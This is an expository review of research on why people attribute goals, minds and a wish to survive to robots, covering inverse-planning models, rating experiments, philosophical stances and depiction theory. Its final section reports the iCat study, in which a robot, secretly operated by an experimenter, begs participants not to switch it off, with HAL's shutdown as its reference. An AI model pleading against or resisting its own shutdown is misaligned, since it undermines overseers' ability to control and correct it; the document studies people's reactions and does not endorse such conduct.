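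Baker and colleagues told their participants that the dots were intelligent aliens, so people had to decide which goal a dot had, not whether it had one. This limits how far the results apply to robots. The researchers proposed adding a higher level to the model, at which the observer compares intentional agents with inanimate objects and living things that have no intentions. *Mental inference* models a related judgement, about what kind of mind something has. Its participants could tell what an agent was able to represent in its mind after watching a few seconds of moving shapes.

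### What a cost reveals

A goal may matter a great deal to an agent or hardly at all. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people judge this by assuming that others weigh what they gain against what they spend:

utility = reward from the outcome − cost of the actions

On this assumption, an agent acts only if the reward outweighs the effort, so the effort sets a lower bound on how much the agent values the goal. If someone climbs to the top shelf for an orange, the orange must be worth more to them than the effort of climbing. Taking an apple from the table tells us much less, because even a slight liking for apples would be enough. Refusals tell us more when the effort required is small. Someone who won't reach across the table for something can't value it much, but someone who won't climb a mountain for it may still value it highly.

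Ten-month-olds already seem to use costs in this way. In one experiment with older children, five-year-olds saw a puppet take crackers when crackers and cookies were equally far away, but cookies when the cookies were closer. The puppet had chosen each snack once, yet the children said it preferred crackers. An earlier study, also called *The naïve utility calculus* (2015), asked people to judge costs and rewards together as agents travelled through more complicated scenes. The utility model fitted their answers better than simple goal inference did.

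Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limping robot needs 2 units of effort to cross the laboratory on six legs and 10 on five. Under the calculus, a viewer who saw it cross before the accident could conclude only that it values reaching the wall at more than 2, but after the accident that minimum rises to 10. The robot seems to want to reach the wall far more, although nothing about the destination or the robot's instructions has changed.

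But the viewer had to estimate the cost, and could easily get it wrong. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues stress that costs are subjective, and suggest that people may misjudge others by assuming that everyone's costs are like their own. Walking on a stump would be very painful for a person, but a robot with a fixed policy doesn't weigh effort at all. The calculus also applies to intentional choices, not reflexes, so if the robot could not have stopped, the fact that it kept going doesn't set a lower bound on how much it wanted anything.

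Jara-Ettinger and colleagues present the calculus as an account of how people think others decide, which may differ from how anyone actually decides. A viewer could therefore apply it correctly and still be wrong about the robot.

### Two recoveries and a hazard

Bayes' rule also shows what an observer can and cannot infer from a recovery about whether a robot's goal is to survive. In an example with invented numbers, an observer initially gives a probability of 0.90 to the robot having no goal, 0.08 to its goal being to move forward, and 0.02 to its goal being to survive. The observer thinks the robot would get going again after damage with a probability of 0.05 if it had no goal, and 0.8 if it had either goal.

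After the robot recovers twice, the calculation is 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00225 for no goal, 0.08 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0512 for moving forward, and 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0128 for surviving. Dividing each result by their total, 0.06625, gives the probability of each explanation. The robot then walks on into a hazard. The probability of its doing so is 0.8 if it only wants to go forward, 0.05 if it wants to survive, and 0.5 if it has no goal.

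| | No goal | Goal of moving forward | Goal of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| After one recovery | 36% | 51% | 13% |
| After two recoveries | 3% | 77% | 19% |
| After walking into the hazard | 3% | 96% | 1.5% |

Two recoveries nearly rule out the possibility that the robot has no goal. They also raise the probability of a survival goal from 2% to 19%, which may be why a recovery can feel like evidence of a will to live. But they don't favour survival over moving forward, which was four times as probable at the start and remains so after both recoveries. Walking into the hazard, as Tilden's minesweeper did with every mine, does distinguish the two goals, and raises the odds in favour of moving forward from 4:1 to 64:1.

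The odds stay at 4 to 1 for any starting numbers, provided that recovery is equally likely under both goals. This assumption is disputable, because an injured animal that wants to live may lie still. If so, getting up and walking on would count against a survival goal. The starting numbers matter more for someone who clicked on a headline about robots that refuse to die. If that person begins with 5% for each goal, two recoveries raise both to about 48% without favouring survival. The hazard would still cut the probability of a survival goal to about 6%.

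Multiplying by 0.8 twice also treats the second recovery as independent evidence. An observer who knows that engineers trained the robot for this exact injury would learn little from seeing it recover again.

The table has no column for a goal that is the robot's own. If a trained policy and a creature with wishes would move in the same way, the movements are equally probable under both, and an observer can't tell them apart by watching more recoveries. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) makes the broader objection that inferring agency only from outward behaviour is circular, because it in effect makes behaviour the criterion for agency. The paper argues that one has to examine the underlying mechanism.

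### What the robot knows and what its body can do

Walking into a hazard is evidence against a wish to survive only if the robot could detect the hazard. The 2009 model by Baker and colleagues assumes that every agent knows the whole grid. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) drops this assumption, and its model infers what an agent sees, believes and wants together. A viewer who reasons this way can still believe that the robot wants to survive by supposing that it never noticed the danger. In the example above, walking into an unseen hazard would be as likely under a survival goal as under a goal of moving forward, so the odds would stay at 4 to 1 in favour of moving forward, and the probability of a survival goal would stay at about 20%.

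In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025), participants ranked statements of belief by how likely they would be to attribute each one to an agent. The best single predictor was whether the belief was causally relevant to what the agent did. For a robot that steps off a ledge, "It thought the floor went on" is such a belief. But a viewer who explains the step this way has already decided that the robot has beliefs.

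An observer could attribute a damaged robot's slowness to a weak body or a weak desire. Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, built a model called SIMPLE that considers both. They made 500 short animations, in the style of Heider and Simmel's film, of two trapezoids of varying size and strength that move about, push discs, and help or obstruct each other. SIMPLE guesses the trapezoids' goals, strengths and attitudes toward each other, then simulates the movements and collisions that would follow. The closer the simulated paths are to those in the animation, the more probable it rates the guess.

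Two hundred people judged 100 of these films, 20 per film. They identified the right goal 78% of the time and the right relationship (friendly, neutral or hostile) 89% of the time. SIMPLE did about as well, except when the trapezoids' goals were to put the same disc in different places. In those films it identified the right goal 59% of the time, compared with 76% for people. It tended to classify one trapezoid as only trying to thwart the other.

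A version of the model without physics did worse overall, though it identified fairly well when two trapezoids had nothing to do with each other. So observers may need to think about forces mainly when something pushes, pulls or gets stuck, as a robot with a jammed leg does. But Ying and colleagues gave every trapezoid one of 36 goals, with no option for having no goal. Their model therefore assumes, as the work on alien dots did seventeen years earlier, that the viewer has already decided to look for a goal.

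### What the viewer brings

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes a three-factor theory of when people anthropomorphise at all, based on what the viewer knows and needs.

People know more about being human than about being anything else, so they readily use this knowledge to understand unfamiliar things, especially things that resemble a person. A 2026 framework for human–robot interaction, *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, lists shape, voice and gestures among the robot features that bring this knowledge to mind. The squeegee arm at the Guggenheim had no human shape, but its bowing and scratching movements could have had the same effect.

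The theory's other two factors are motives. People want to understand and predict the things they deal with, and treating a machine as somebody with intentions is one way to do that. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* reports that readers in one experiment anthropomorphised unpredictable gadgets more than predictable ones. But thinking of a thing in human terms also makes it seem more predictable, so the influence may run both ways. People also want company. *two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2014) contrasts the two motives through friends, whom we want to be close to, and enemies, whose next move we want to anticipate. A soldier might credit a bomb-disposal robot with a mind out of fondness, while a viewer might credit a robot like the Terminator with one out of fear.

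The theory has no formula, so unlike inverse planning, it doesn't give exact numbers. The two accounts still make different predictions in several situations.

| Change in the situation | Inverse planning | Three-factor theory |
|---|---|---|
| Someone removes the obstacle, but the robot still makes the detour | A goal at the far side seems less likely | No clear prediction, though a puzzling path might invite more anthropomorphism |
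| The robot recovers in the same way for the tenth time | The viewer is surer that it has a goal | The viewer has less need to explain it, so anthropomorphises less |
| The viewer is lonely | No difference, unless the prior changes | More anthropomorphism |
| The viewer will have to work beside the robot | No difference, unless the prior changes | More anthropomorphism |

By the tenth recovery, a viewer could be certain that the robot is heading for the wall and also think of it as more of a machine because it always recovers in the same way. These judgements may be compatible, even though they seem to conflict directly. If a questionnaire's only question were whether the robot "wants" to get there, the answers would mix up the two.

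Supporters of inverse planning could also model loneliness as a difference in the prior. Suppose a lonely viewer begins with a 50% chance that the robot in the worked example has no goal, instead of the sceptic's 90%, and divides the rest between the two goals in the same ratio of 4 to 1. After two recoveries, the lonely viewer puts "no goal" at 0.4% and the sceptic puts it at 3.4%, so the gap between them has shrunk from 40 percentage points to 3. If needs affect only the prior, lonely and contented viewers should come to agree as they watch more. If lonely viewers continue to see much more of a mind in the robot, their needs must also affect how they interpret the evidence.

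### The case for quick cues

Some psychologists doubt that viewers do much reasoning of this kind. A few simple features of a movement might trigger the impression of a goal directly, much as a looming shape makes people duck. Baker and colleagues' own results give this idea some support. In their first experiment, a rule that involves no planning, and simply takes the goal to be whatever the dot last moved toward, matched people's judgements almost as well as the best model.

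Eyes and pointed shapes can create such an impression even when there is nothing to reason about. Torabian and Grossman describe "wolfpack" displays, in which arrows that keep pointing at a target seem to chase it, though they move at random. Kawabe, Akiyama and Yokosaka (2025), in *The influence of eye position on the animacy impression*, had a cube-shaped robot drive along an irregular, computer-generated path with eyes displayed on top. People gave it higher ratings for being alive and having intentions when the eyes were on the side it was moving toward. The position of the eyes doesn't make a path more efficient, so it isn't obvious how inverse planning could explain this.

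Legs may matter too. The review *Understanding biological motion through the lens of animate motion processing* discusses the hypotheses of a "life detector" and a "step detector" in vision, which would respond mainly to how feet speed up and slow down. A legged robot might then look alive before the viewer knows where it is going. People can also see animacy without movement. Boger and Firestone (2026), in *Perceiving animacy in ‘identical’ images*, used still pictures, which can't show anyone pursuing a goal. Each picture could look like quite different things, some living and some not, while nearly all its simple visual features stayed the same. They found that vision registers the difference between living and lifeless things, beyond differences in features such as shape and texture. This supports the view that people see animacy, but it counts against explaining it by simple features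 alone.

Quick cues work poorly when the route matters. The latest-heading rule failed when the dot had passed up the gap in the wall, and when people had to predict a new path, the rule's correlation with their answers was only 0.54, against 0.96 for the best planning model. Ying and colleagues found a similar weakness in SocialGNN, a neural network that learns to label scenes from examples without simulating any plans. When two trapezoids tugged a disc in opposite directions, it never labelled them as rivals, and often labelled them as carrying the disc together. One network's failure doesn't show that every account based on cues would fail. Torabian and Grossman describe another model without goals that accurately predicted whether people would see moving shapes as interacting.

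*The Cognitive Architecture of Perceived Animacy* (Gao, Baker and colleagues, 2019) combines the two views. In their model, a fast process searches the whole scene at once for movements that look goal-directed, and a more selective process then works out the intention behind them. With a damaged robot, observers would first notice the lurching and kicking, then infer what the robot wants by reasoning about its route.

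Two films could test this. In one, a robot that has lost a leg thrashes about and gets nowhere. In the other, it moves just as jerkily but limps to the wall. If cues are enough, viewers should be equally likely to say that each robot is trying to get somewhere. If people reason about plans, both robots may look alive, but the one that reaches the wall should seem to want something in particular.

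## Which robot behaviours lead people to see a mind, and whether they mean it

Researchers can test which behaviours make people see a mind in a robot by filming two robots that differ in one behaviour and asking viewers to rate both. The ratings are easier to collect than to interpret. When viewers agree that a box on wheels has some mental ability, they may believe it, they may be playing along, or they may have found no easier way to describe what the box did.

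### One behaviour at a time

Jan Pohl and colleagues ran five experiments for *Attribution of Selfhood Based on Simple Behavioral Cues*, published in the journal Cognitive Science in March 2026. They used small vehicles without faces or limbs, because a humanlike robot might get high ratings whatever it did. The instructions called the vehicles "entities" and never "robots". A person drove them by remote control, so the ratings measure what people read into a movement, whatever produced it.

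In each experiment, 80 people from the UK took part online. They watched five short films of a robot that showed a certain behaviour, alternating with five of a robot that didn't. They then rated both robots on sliders from 0 to 100. One questionnaire covered "agency", which in this research means abilities such as memory and self-control, and "experience", which means the capacity to feel things such as hunger or fear. Another covered how alive, humanlike, likeable, intelligent and safe each robot seemed. Pohl and colleagues call all these qualities together "selfhood", and they deliberately leave the word as vague as it is in everyday use.

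In the first experiment, one robot drove into a white cardboard cube and kept pushing it, while the other stopped as soon as it touched the cube. Viewers agreed that the first robot had more effect on its surroundings (67 against 37). But even though it persisted, in a crude way, they rated the robot that stopped as more intelligent and as having more agency, apparently because it seemed to notice the cube.

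The second experiment tested equifinality, which Heider described as reaching a constant end by varying means. One robot always stopped in the gap between two cubes close together, while the other stopped beside one of the more distant cubes. The robot that always stopped in the gap got higher ratings for both agency and experience. This was the only behaviour in the series that raised ratings for experience, although nothing in these films suggested that the robot could feel anything.

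In the third experiment, the researchers marked a finishing line with tape and arranged boxes to create a short route and a long route to it. Viewers rated the robot that took the short route slightly higher on agency (53 against 48). They rated the one that took the long route as safer and much more humanlike (49 against 33), and thought it moved at a more human speed. A robot can therefore seem more like an agent and less like a person at the same time. This matters for damaged robots, which are usually slow and inefficient.

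The fourth experiment, on learning, used pairs of films. In some pairs, both robots first tried a path that looked short, found it blocked, turned back and took the other path. On the second trip, one robot went straight to the open path and the other tried the blocked one again. In the remaining pairs, both robots first took the longer path, and only one switched to the shorter path on its second trip.

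In the last experiment, black cubes stood in one area and white cubes in another. One robot stayed in the area where it had started, and the other drove through both. This was meant to suggest sensitivity to context, but viewers noticed no reliable difference between the robots (p = 0.059), so the researchers did not analyse the ratings of mind.

| Behaviour shown by one of the two robots | Agency | Experience | Seeming alive | Seeming humanlike | Intelligence (revised scale) |
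|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the cube | Lower | No difference | No difference | No difference | Lower |
| Always stops in the gap | Higher | Higher | Higher (p = 0.048) | No difference | Higher |
| Takes the short route | Higher | No difference | No difference | Lower | Higher |
| Learns from the first trip | Higher | No difference | No difference (p = 0.051) | Higher | Higher |
| Stays among cubes of one colour | Not analysed | Not analysed | Not analysed | Not analysed | Not analysed |

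These effects are fairly small. In the three experiments where the behaviour changed the ratings overall, it accounted for 3 to 5% of their variation. The results for intelligence also depend on which version of the scale is used. On the original version, the ratings did not differ significantly in the second, third and fourth experiments, although the paper's text lists all three as showing a significant difference. With nine scales in each experiment, a p-value of 0.048 is weak evidence.

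### A part taken for the whole

The robot that always stopped in the gap also got higher ratings for efficiency, learning and its effect on its surroundings, although neither robot had moved a cube. Pohl and colleagues had instead expected viewers to identify each behaviour correctly. Across all the experiments, nearly all the ratings rose and fell together. The researchers compare this to the halo effect, in which people assume, for example, that an attractive person is also intelligent. They propose that a viewer who perceives one feature associated with having a self assumes the other features are present too, an explanation they call *pars pro toto*, Latin for "a part for the whole".

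The researchers offer two possible explanations. The first is that seeing the robot aim for the gap reminds viewers of other things that aiming creatures do, such as learning. The second is that the ideas overlap, because aiming for the gap may already count, in ordinary language, as paying attention to one's surroundings. They concede that the two explanations will be hard to tell apart and that both may be true.

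Another possible explanation is a halo effect, in which people who rate two robots side by side pick a favourite and rate it higher on everything. The third experiment is evidence against this, since viewers rated one robot higher on agency and the other higher on human likeness. But the order of the questions may have contributed to the halo effect. Everybody first answered questions about the behaviours, and some of these questions already used mental terms, for instance by asking whether the robot seemed to want to change its environment.

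If the part-for-whole account is right, it helps explain how a viewer gets from "it started walking again" to "it wants to live". On this account, the viewer sees the robot start walking again and infers a wish to live because the two usually go together. The experiments did not test that step, because none of the scales included a question about whether a robot wanted to go on existing.

### Robots that react, cheat, surprise or don't bother

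Experiments have found other behaviours that lead people to talk of intentions, and most involve responding to somebody. *Reactive Movements of Non-humanoid Robots Cause Intention Attribution in Humans* (Terada, Shamoto and colleagues, 2007) reports that people attributed intentions to a robotic chair and a robotic cube when these moved in reaction to what the person did. Pohl and colleagues cite a similar finding that changing only the speed and path of an automatic door's movement made people see the door as gesturing and credit it with thought and intent.

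Short, Hart and colleagues (2010), in *No fair!!*, had people play rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot. The robot played honestly with some people, but with others it sometimes announced that it had won a round it had lost, or changed its hand after seeing theirs. People engaged more with the cheating robot and attributed more mental states to it. Cheating resembles the mechanical claw shutting the box in the experiment with babies, because in both the machine works against somebody. It also resembles recovery in one respect, since a robot that switches from a losing hand to a winning one changes its method but keeps the same goal.

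Cheating is also surprising, and surprise alone may lead people to see a mind. In *Making sense by making sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) tested the part of the three-factor theory that concerns the wish to understand and predict things. People anthropomorphised machines more when the machines seemed unpredictable, and when the researchers gave people an incentive to predict what a machine would do. Brain scans suggested that people thought about the unpredictable machines much as they think about other people's minds.

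Unpredictability cannot be the only cause. In the second experiment by Pohl and colleagues, viewers gave higher ratings to the robot whose stopping place they could have predicted after one or two films. Perhaps people look for a mind when a machine puzzles them, and find it more convincing when the behaviour turns out to have a purpose. A robot's first recovery from damage fits this pattern, because the robot does something odd that makes sense a few seconds later.

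In *When robots appear to have a mind*, Van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019) showed people videos of the small humanoid robot Nao failing at tasks, either because it seemed unable to do them or because it seemed not to try. People attributed more agency, and to some extent more responsibility, to the robot that seemed not to try. This makes sense if agency means that one could have done otherwise. But it fits poorly with the idea that visible struggle creates the impression of a will, because a damaged robot that keeps stumbling fails for lack of ability, the condition that received lower ratings. People may be more impressed by the moment when the robot finds another way to walk than by the struggle before it.

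### The comparison these experiments leave out

None of these experiments compares a robot that recovers from damage with one that stops. The learning experiment comes closest, because its robots met a blocked path, but both turned back and reached the line by another route. Viewers were therefore comparing two robots that kept going, one of which had a better memory.

A direct test would need at least four films of the same robot walking toward the same mark.

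| | The robot goes on, limping | The robot stays where it is |
|---|---|---|
| A leg breaks off | Recovery | Breakdown |
| The robot halts for no visible reason | Pause | Stop |

The two films in which the robot goes on would need to show the same limp and the same length of halt. If recovery itself matters, going on should raise the ratings more after the robot loses a leg than after an unexplained halt. If people respond mainly to the damage, both robots that lose a leg should get higher ratings, including the one that never moves again. If only movement toward a mark matters, the two robots that go on should get equal ratings.

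The questions would matter as much as the films. Viewers should say separately whether the robot was heading for the mark, whether reaching it was the robot's own goal, and whether the robot wanted to keep existing. A single scale for "mind" would merge these three claims. If Pohl and colleagues are right about the halo effect, a high rating on one question may also raise the ratings on the others, so different groups of viewers should answer different questions.

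### What a rating measures

*Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues, 2019) presents InStance, a questionnaire designed to measure how readily people adopt Dennett's intentional stance toward a robot. Each of the 34 items shows the childlike robot iCub in a series of three photographs, with one description that refers to mental states and another that refers to mechanisms. An invented example would be "iCub wants to win the game" and "iCub is carrying out the next step of its program". Participants move a slider toward the description they find more fitting. On average they leaned toward the mechanical descriptions, but they preferred the mental ones for some scenes.

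An answer near the middle of the single slider is hard to interpret, because people will put it there whether they think both descriptions are true, think neither is, or don't care. A clear preference for "wants" is also ambiguous, because a person can find the intentional stance useful for iCub without believing that iCub has desires.

The same uncertainty appears across the research. In *Mental State Attribution to Robots*, Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke (2022) reviewed 155 empirical studies and found that people attribute mental states more readily to robots than to computers, and more readily still to humans. They also found that what people report about a robot's mind does not always match their non-verbal behaviour or brain activity.

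Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, avoided the problem of direct questions by never asking about minds. They showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three household robots: a plain machine with an arm and a gripper, Nao, or a lifelike copy of a woman. On an existing scale of human likeness from 0 to 100, the three score about 10, 46 and 97. Each participant read about ten household actions by the robot and wrote the explanation they would expect it to give for each.

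People referred to a mental ability in 64% of their explanations for the plainest robot, 72% for Nao and 74% for the lifelike robot, so appearance made a modest difference (a correlation of 0.18). They did not cite desires significantly more often for more humanlike robots (a correlation of 0.06, p = 0.42). They cited a feeling in only four of 1,800 answers, including one in which the robot was fed up with being indoors.

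Kopecka and Such suggest that people may spontaneously perceive a mind even in the plainest robot, but become more cautious when asked directly. In an earlier study, people who were asked directly credited robots with minds only above a certain level of human likeness. But the newer study used generous coding, which counted "To keep the plant healthy" as a desire and "The fridge was empty" as perception. The first could be a purely teleological explanation in Csibra and Gergely's sense, and the same words could explain a garden sprinkler. The participants had also read that the robot worked autonomously, and they never saw it do anything.

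### Saying, supposing and believing

The review by Thellman and colleagues gives the example of people who say their robot lawnmower wants to avoid the trees but would not say it has a mind or desires. The reviewers conclude that people can attribute a mental state without committing to whether it is real. The philosopher Edoardo Datteri disagrees. In *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (2024), he argues that attributing a desire to a robot means believing that the robot has it. Although people can say something without meaning it literally, they cannot believe it non-literally. On his view, the lawnmower's owner has therefore not attributed a desire to the machine, and only talks as if it had one.

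This is partly a dispute about the word "attribute", and Datteri presents his definition as a proposal. The definition is still useful because it leads us to ask what the speaker does believe. Datteri distinguishes several possibilities, which he calls folk-ontological stances (ordinary people's views about what exists). The table applies them to a viewer who says, "The robot wants to reach the wall."

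| Stance | What the viewer believes |
|---|---|
| Realism | The robot has this desire |
| Eliminativism | The robot has no desires, and the viewer says so for some other reason, such as to influence a listener |
| Reductionism | The robot is in some physical or computational state that makes the sentence a reasonable thing to say |
| Fictionalism | The robot wants to reach the wall in a story that the viewer is making up or following |
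| Agnosticism | Nothing either way |

Datteri treats instrumentalism separately because it is a decision, not a belief. To predict where the robot will go, an instrumentalist supposes that it wants to reach the wall, much as a mathematician can accept a premise for the sake of a proof. Someone who makes that decision can also hold any of the other views, including realism.

People with different views about whether a robot has a mind might move a rating slider to the same point. An engineer who knows that the program contains a target position and a child who thinks the robot will be sad if it doesn't arrive can both agree strongly that it "wants" to get there. Datteri also cites research in which the same person spontaneously describes a robot in mental terms but, after careful reflection, denies that it has a mind. So one person's answers may express different stances from one minute to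 the next.

### Robots as puppets

Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, have worked out the fictionalist possibility in most detail for robots that people deal with socially. They ask why people greet such robots and chat with them while knowing that the robots are machines. They argue that people treat the robot as a depiction of somebody, as they do a puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy.

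In their account, a depiction has three layers. Michelangelo's *David* is a block of marble, a statue of a man, and a means of imagining the biblical David before his fight with Goliath. Someone can point at it and truthfully say "That is marble from Carrara", "That is a statue" or "That is David", and listeners will know which layer is meant. Honda's humanoid robot Asimo is likewise a machine, a figure with the shape and movements of a person, and a character who likes to kick footballs. A statue leads viewers to imagine another time and place, while a robot or a puppet brings the character into the room, where what happens can be real, as when Asimo kicks an actual ball to somebody.

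People can get absorbed in the character a robot depicts while remaining aware of the machine, just as the audience at *Hamlet* is shocked when Polonius dies but doesn't call an ambulance. Clark and Fischer note that when a robot's finger breaks off, a person may be sad because the character is in pain or because the machine needs repairing. The same two reactions are possible when someone sees a robot lose a leg.

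They support this account with examples of people who switch between layers. A serving robot called Smooth offered water to three Danes and said "Cheers!" One woman raised her glass and answered "Cheers", then turned to her friends and spoke Danish in front of the robot, which would be rude with a foreign guest. On an internet forum, owners of Sony's robot dog Aibo wrote of caring about it as a pal, yet 75% of the postings also contained words such as "toy", "battery" or "computer". People also vary in their willingness to play along. When robots greeted people, 97% returned the greeting in one study, 78% in another and 40% in a third. If people responded to robots automatically, as an older theory holds, these figures should differ less.

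Clark and Fischer cite a study in which 90 children and teenagers, aged 9 to 15, spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot, Robovie. Afterwards, 60% said that Robovie had feelings, and 89% said that a person could sell Robovie. Clark and Fischer find this contradictory unless the first answer was about the character and the second about the machine. But people sell dogs, and most people think that dogs have feelings, so the answers would also fit a child who literally believed that Robovie had feelings and an owner. When the researchers asked whether Robovie was a living being, 14% said yes, 48% said no and 38% would not commit to either answer. One participant called him "half living, half not", which seems an unlikely way to describe a puppet.

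### The replies

The article appeared with a large set of commentaries, many of them critical. Malle and Zhao (2023) point out that the article conflates the philosophical claim that robots are only depictions of agents with the empirical claim that people think of them as depictions. Either could be true without the other. For example, a robot could be only an elaborate puppet even if its owner sincerely believes that it loves her.

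Some commentators deny the second claim. *On depicting social agents* (Clark and Fischer, 2023), a response to them, quotes Friedman and Tasimi's suggestion that people may see robots as genuine agents with limited minds and moral worth. This would explain the answers about Robovie at least as well as pretence does. The paper also quotes Orgs and Cross, who argue that a robot that hands somebody a glass of water has really interacted with that person and isn't posing as anything. Clark and Fischer answer that a depiction can have real effects and stir real feelings, as films do. That seems right, but it means that evidence of such effects and feelings can't settle the disagreement.

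Other replies concern what goes on in people's heads. Reeves argues that some responses to robots are immediate and don't depend on imagination, like the lurch in the stomach when the camera at a giant-screen cinema flies over a ridge. Clark and Fischer agree, and think such responses help make depictions absorbing. Hortensius and Wiese (2023), in *A neurocognitive view on the depiction of social robots*, want evidence from the brain as well as from behaviour. Rueben (2023), in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*, doubts that people can reliably report whether they are treating a robot as a depiction, which would limit what researchers can learn by asking them if they were pretending.

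Unlike the critics who want less depiction, *Who's there* argues that all social interaction, including interaction between people, involves depicting social roles. A waiter plays the role of a waiter, but nobody concludes that the waiter has no mind. Someone's response to a role therefore tells us little about whether they think there is a mind behind it.

In one study, people rated gadgets, including an alarm clock that rolls away from its owner and a pillow that hugs, on how far each had "free will" or "a mind of its own". Clark and Fischer say that the participants had no choice but to take these words as metaphors, and that anyone asked whether the pillow *literally* had free will would say no. This is hard to dispute for a pillow, but it is a prediction when applied to robots, and the many realists in the 2026 survey by Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues count against it.

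The depiction account also fits some persistent machines better than others. Clark and Fischer stress that viewers of a depiction try to work out what its makers meant them to imagine. The arm at the Guggenheim, with its bows and bloodlike fluid, suits this description well. A six-legged laboratory robot that loses a leg suits it less well, because its engineers built it to walk and perhaps did not mean it to portray anyone. Clark and Fischer insist that a driver who pleads with a car that won't start does not thereby make the car a depiction of an agent. By that standard, a viewer who says that the laboratory robot refuses to die is closer to the driver than to an audience at a puppet show, unless a headline or film-maker has presented the robot as a character.

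### How to tell belief from pretence and convenient speech

A viewer who says the robot wants to reach the wall could mean it literally, be going along with a fiction, or be using the shortest wording. Datteri calls the last of these reductionism or instrumentalism. In some situations, viewers behave differently depending on which they mean, and researchers could create those situations.

| What the researcher does | Literal belief | Pretence | Convenient speech |
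|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the robot really wants this or only moves as if it did | "Really" | "As if", perhaps with some annoyance at the spoiled game | "As if" |
| Offers money for predicting a case where the supposed want and the program lead to different actions | Bets on the want | Bets on the program | Bets on the program |
| Explains in full how the robot works | Gives up the belief, or argues that the explanation leaves something out | Can carry on as before | Carries on only while "wants" remains useful |
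| Supplies an equally short mechanical phrase | Feels that the phrase misses something | Avoids it while the game lasts | Uses it readily |
| Asks whether the robot was disappointed when it fell | Treats this as a question of fact | Invents an answer freely | Finds the question beside the point |

Asking viewers to bet on what the robot will do next is the hardest of these tests to fake. Suppose a viewer knows that the robot's program contains only a command to walk forward, and that its sensors can detect a drop ahead. A viewer who sincerely thinks the robot wants to survive should bet that it will stop, while one who was enjoying a story about a brave little robot should bet that it will walk over the edge. The test works only if viewers understand the program equally well, since someone might bet on stopping just because they assume engineers build in a safety routine.

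No single test is enough to show whether people mean what they say. The question with "really" in it may prompt people to give the answer that sounds sensible, and Rueben's doubts about self-reports apply fully to it. Explaining the mechanism may change nothing for a viewer who thinks a mind can consist of such mechanisms, a view that a philosopher might defend with good arguments. The last two tests in the table depend on how people talk, which is what the tests are meant to interpret.

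What people do can reveal more than what they say, but it also needs interpretation. In *Too good to be true*, Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024) studied how people respond when a robot is too generous. In earlier research with a human giver, 39% of people accepted a free cookie in person, but only 21% did when the giver offered two dollars with it. They apparently imagined a hidden catch. Lebrun and colleagues repeated the experiment with a human and a robot, in person and on a screen. People accepted the robot's offers more often than the human's, but the added money made them less willing to accept from either.

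People who turn down two dollars from a robot are doing more than choosing a convenient word. Lebrun and colleagues infer from such refusals that people can treat a robot as an agent with hidden intentions. Clark and Fischer argue that people usually know a social robot acts on behalf of its makers or owners, so the participants may instead have been suspicious of whoever put the robot there. A researcher could test which explanation is right by telling some participants that the robot's owners had planned the offer and others that the owners knew nothing about it. If people suspect the owners, the second group should have less reason to refuse.

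People's answers may also depend on when they are asked. The Danish woman toasted the robot and then talked across it within seconds. Researchers could stop a film just after the robot gets going again, ask one group of viewers what it wants, and ask another group the same question the next day. Viewers who believe the robot wants something should mostly still say so a day later, while those who were only caught up in the story should by then describe it as a machine.

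## What happens when people must harm a robot or switch it off

People can easily say that a robot wants to live without believing it. Some researchers have therefore left people alone with a robot and told them to switch it off, or handed them a hammer to hit it with. Somebody who thinks the robot has something to lose should hesitate or refuse. These experiments test whether people think a robot wants to survive more directly than ratings of short films do, but people can also hesitate for other reasons.

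### Robots that ask to stay on

*Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) takes its title from the song that the computer HAL sings as an astronaut shuts it down in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The paper's robot, iCat, is 38 centimetres tall and has a catlike face with moving eyebrows, eyelids and mouth.

Each participant played Mastermind with iCat for eight minutes, working with it to find a hidden combination of colours. iCat gave some people good suggestions and others poor ones. It either asked nicely to make a suggestion or insisted that it was its turn. An experimenter in another room controlled everything it did. The participants had read beforehand that they would have to switch iCat off after the game, and that this would erase its memory and personality forever. When the order came over a walkie-talkie, iCat began to beg. To switch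 it off, people had to turn a dial, and its speech slowed as the dial turned.

All 38 people in the analysis switched iCat off. The table shows how long they took from the order until the dial reached "off".

| iCat during the game | People | Average time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good suggestions, agreeable | 8 | 34.5 s | 23.1 s |
| Good suggestions, disagreeable | 8 | 15.3 s | 8.9 s |
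| Poor suggestions, agreeable | 11 | 17.7 s | 17.3 s |
| Poor suggestions, disagreeable | 11 | 11.8 s | 6.1 s |

Turning the dial took only a second or two, so nearly all the delay came before people turned it. In a report by the US radio network NPR, carried by member station KAZU (2013), Bartneck said that people argued with the robot, told it they were sorry but it had to be done, and then still didn't do it.

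Hesitating to switch off a robot doesn't show that people see it as alive. Bartneck and colleagues conclude that people see an intelligent, agreeable robot as more alive, because switching it off would not matter if it were not alive to some degree. But people may also hesitate before wiping a hard disk with years of somebody's work on it, and the instructions had said that iCat's memory would be gone for good. The groups were very small, and the researchers ask readers to treat the results with great care. Most importantly, iCat begged in every condition, so the experiment can't show how the begging affected people's hesitation. The hesitation times include the time people spent listening to iCat beg.

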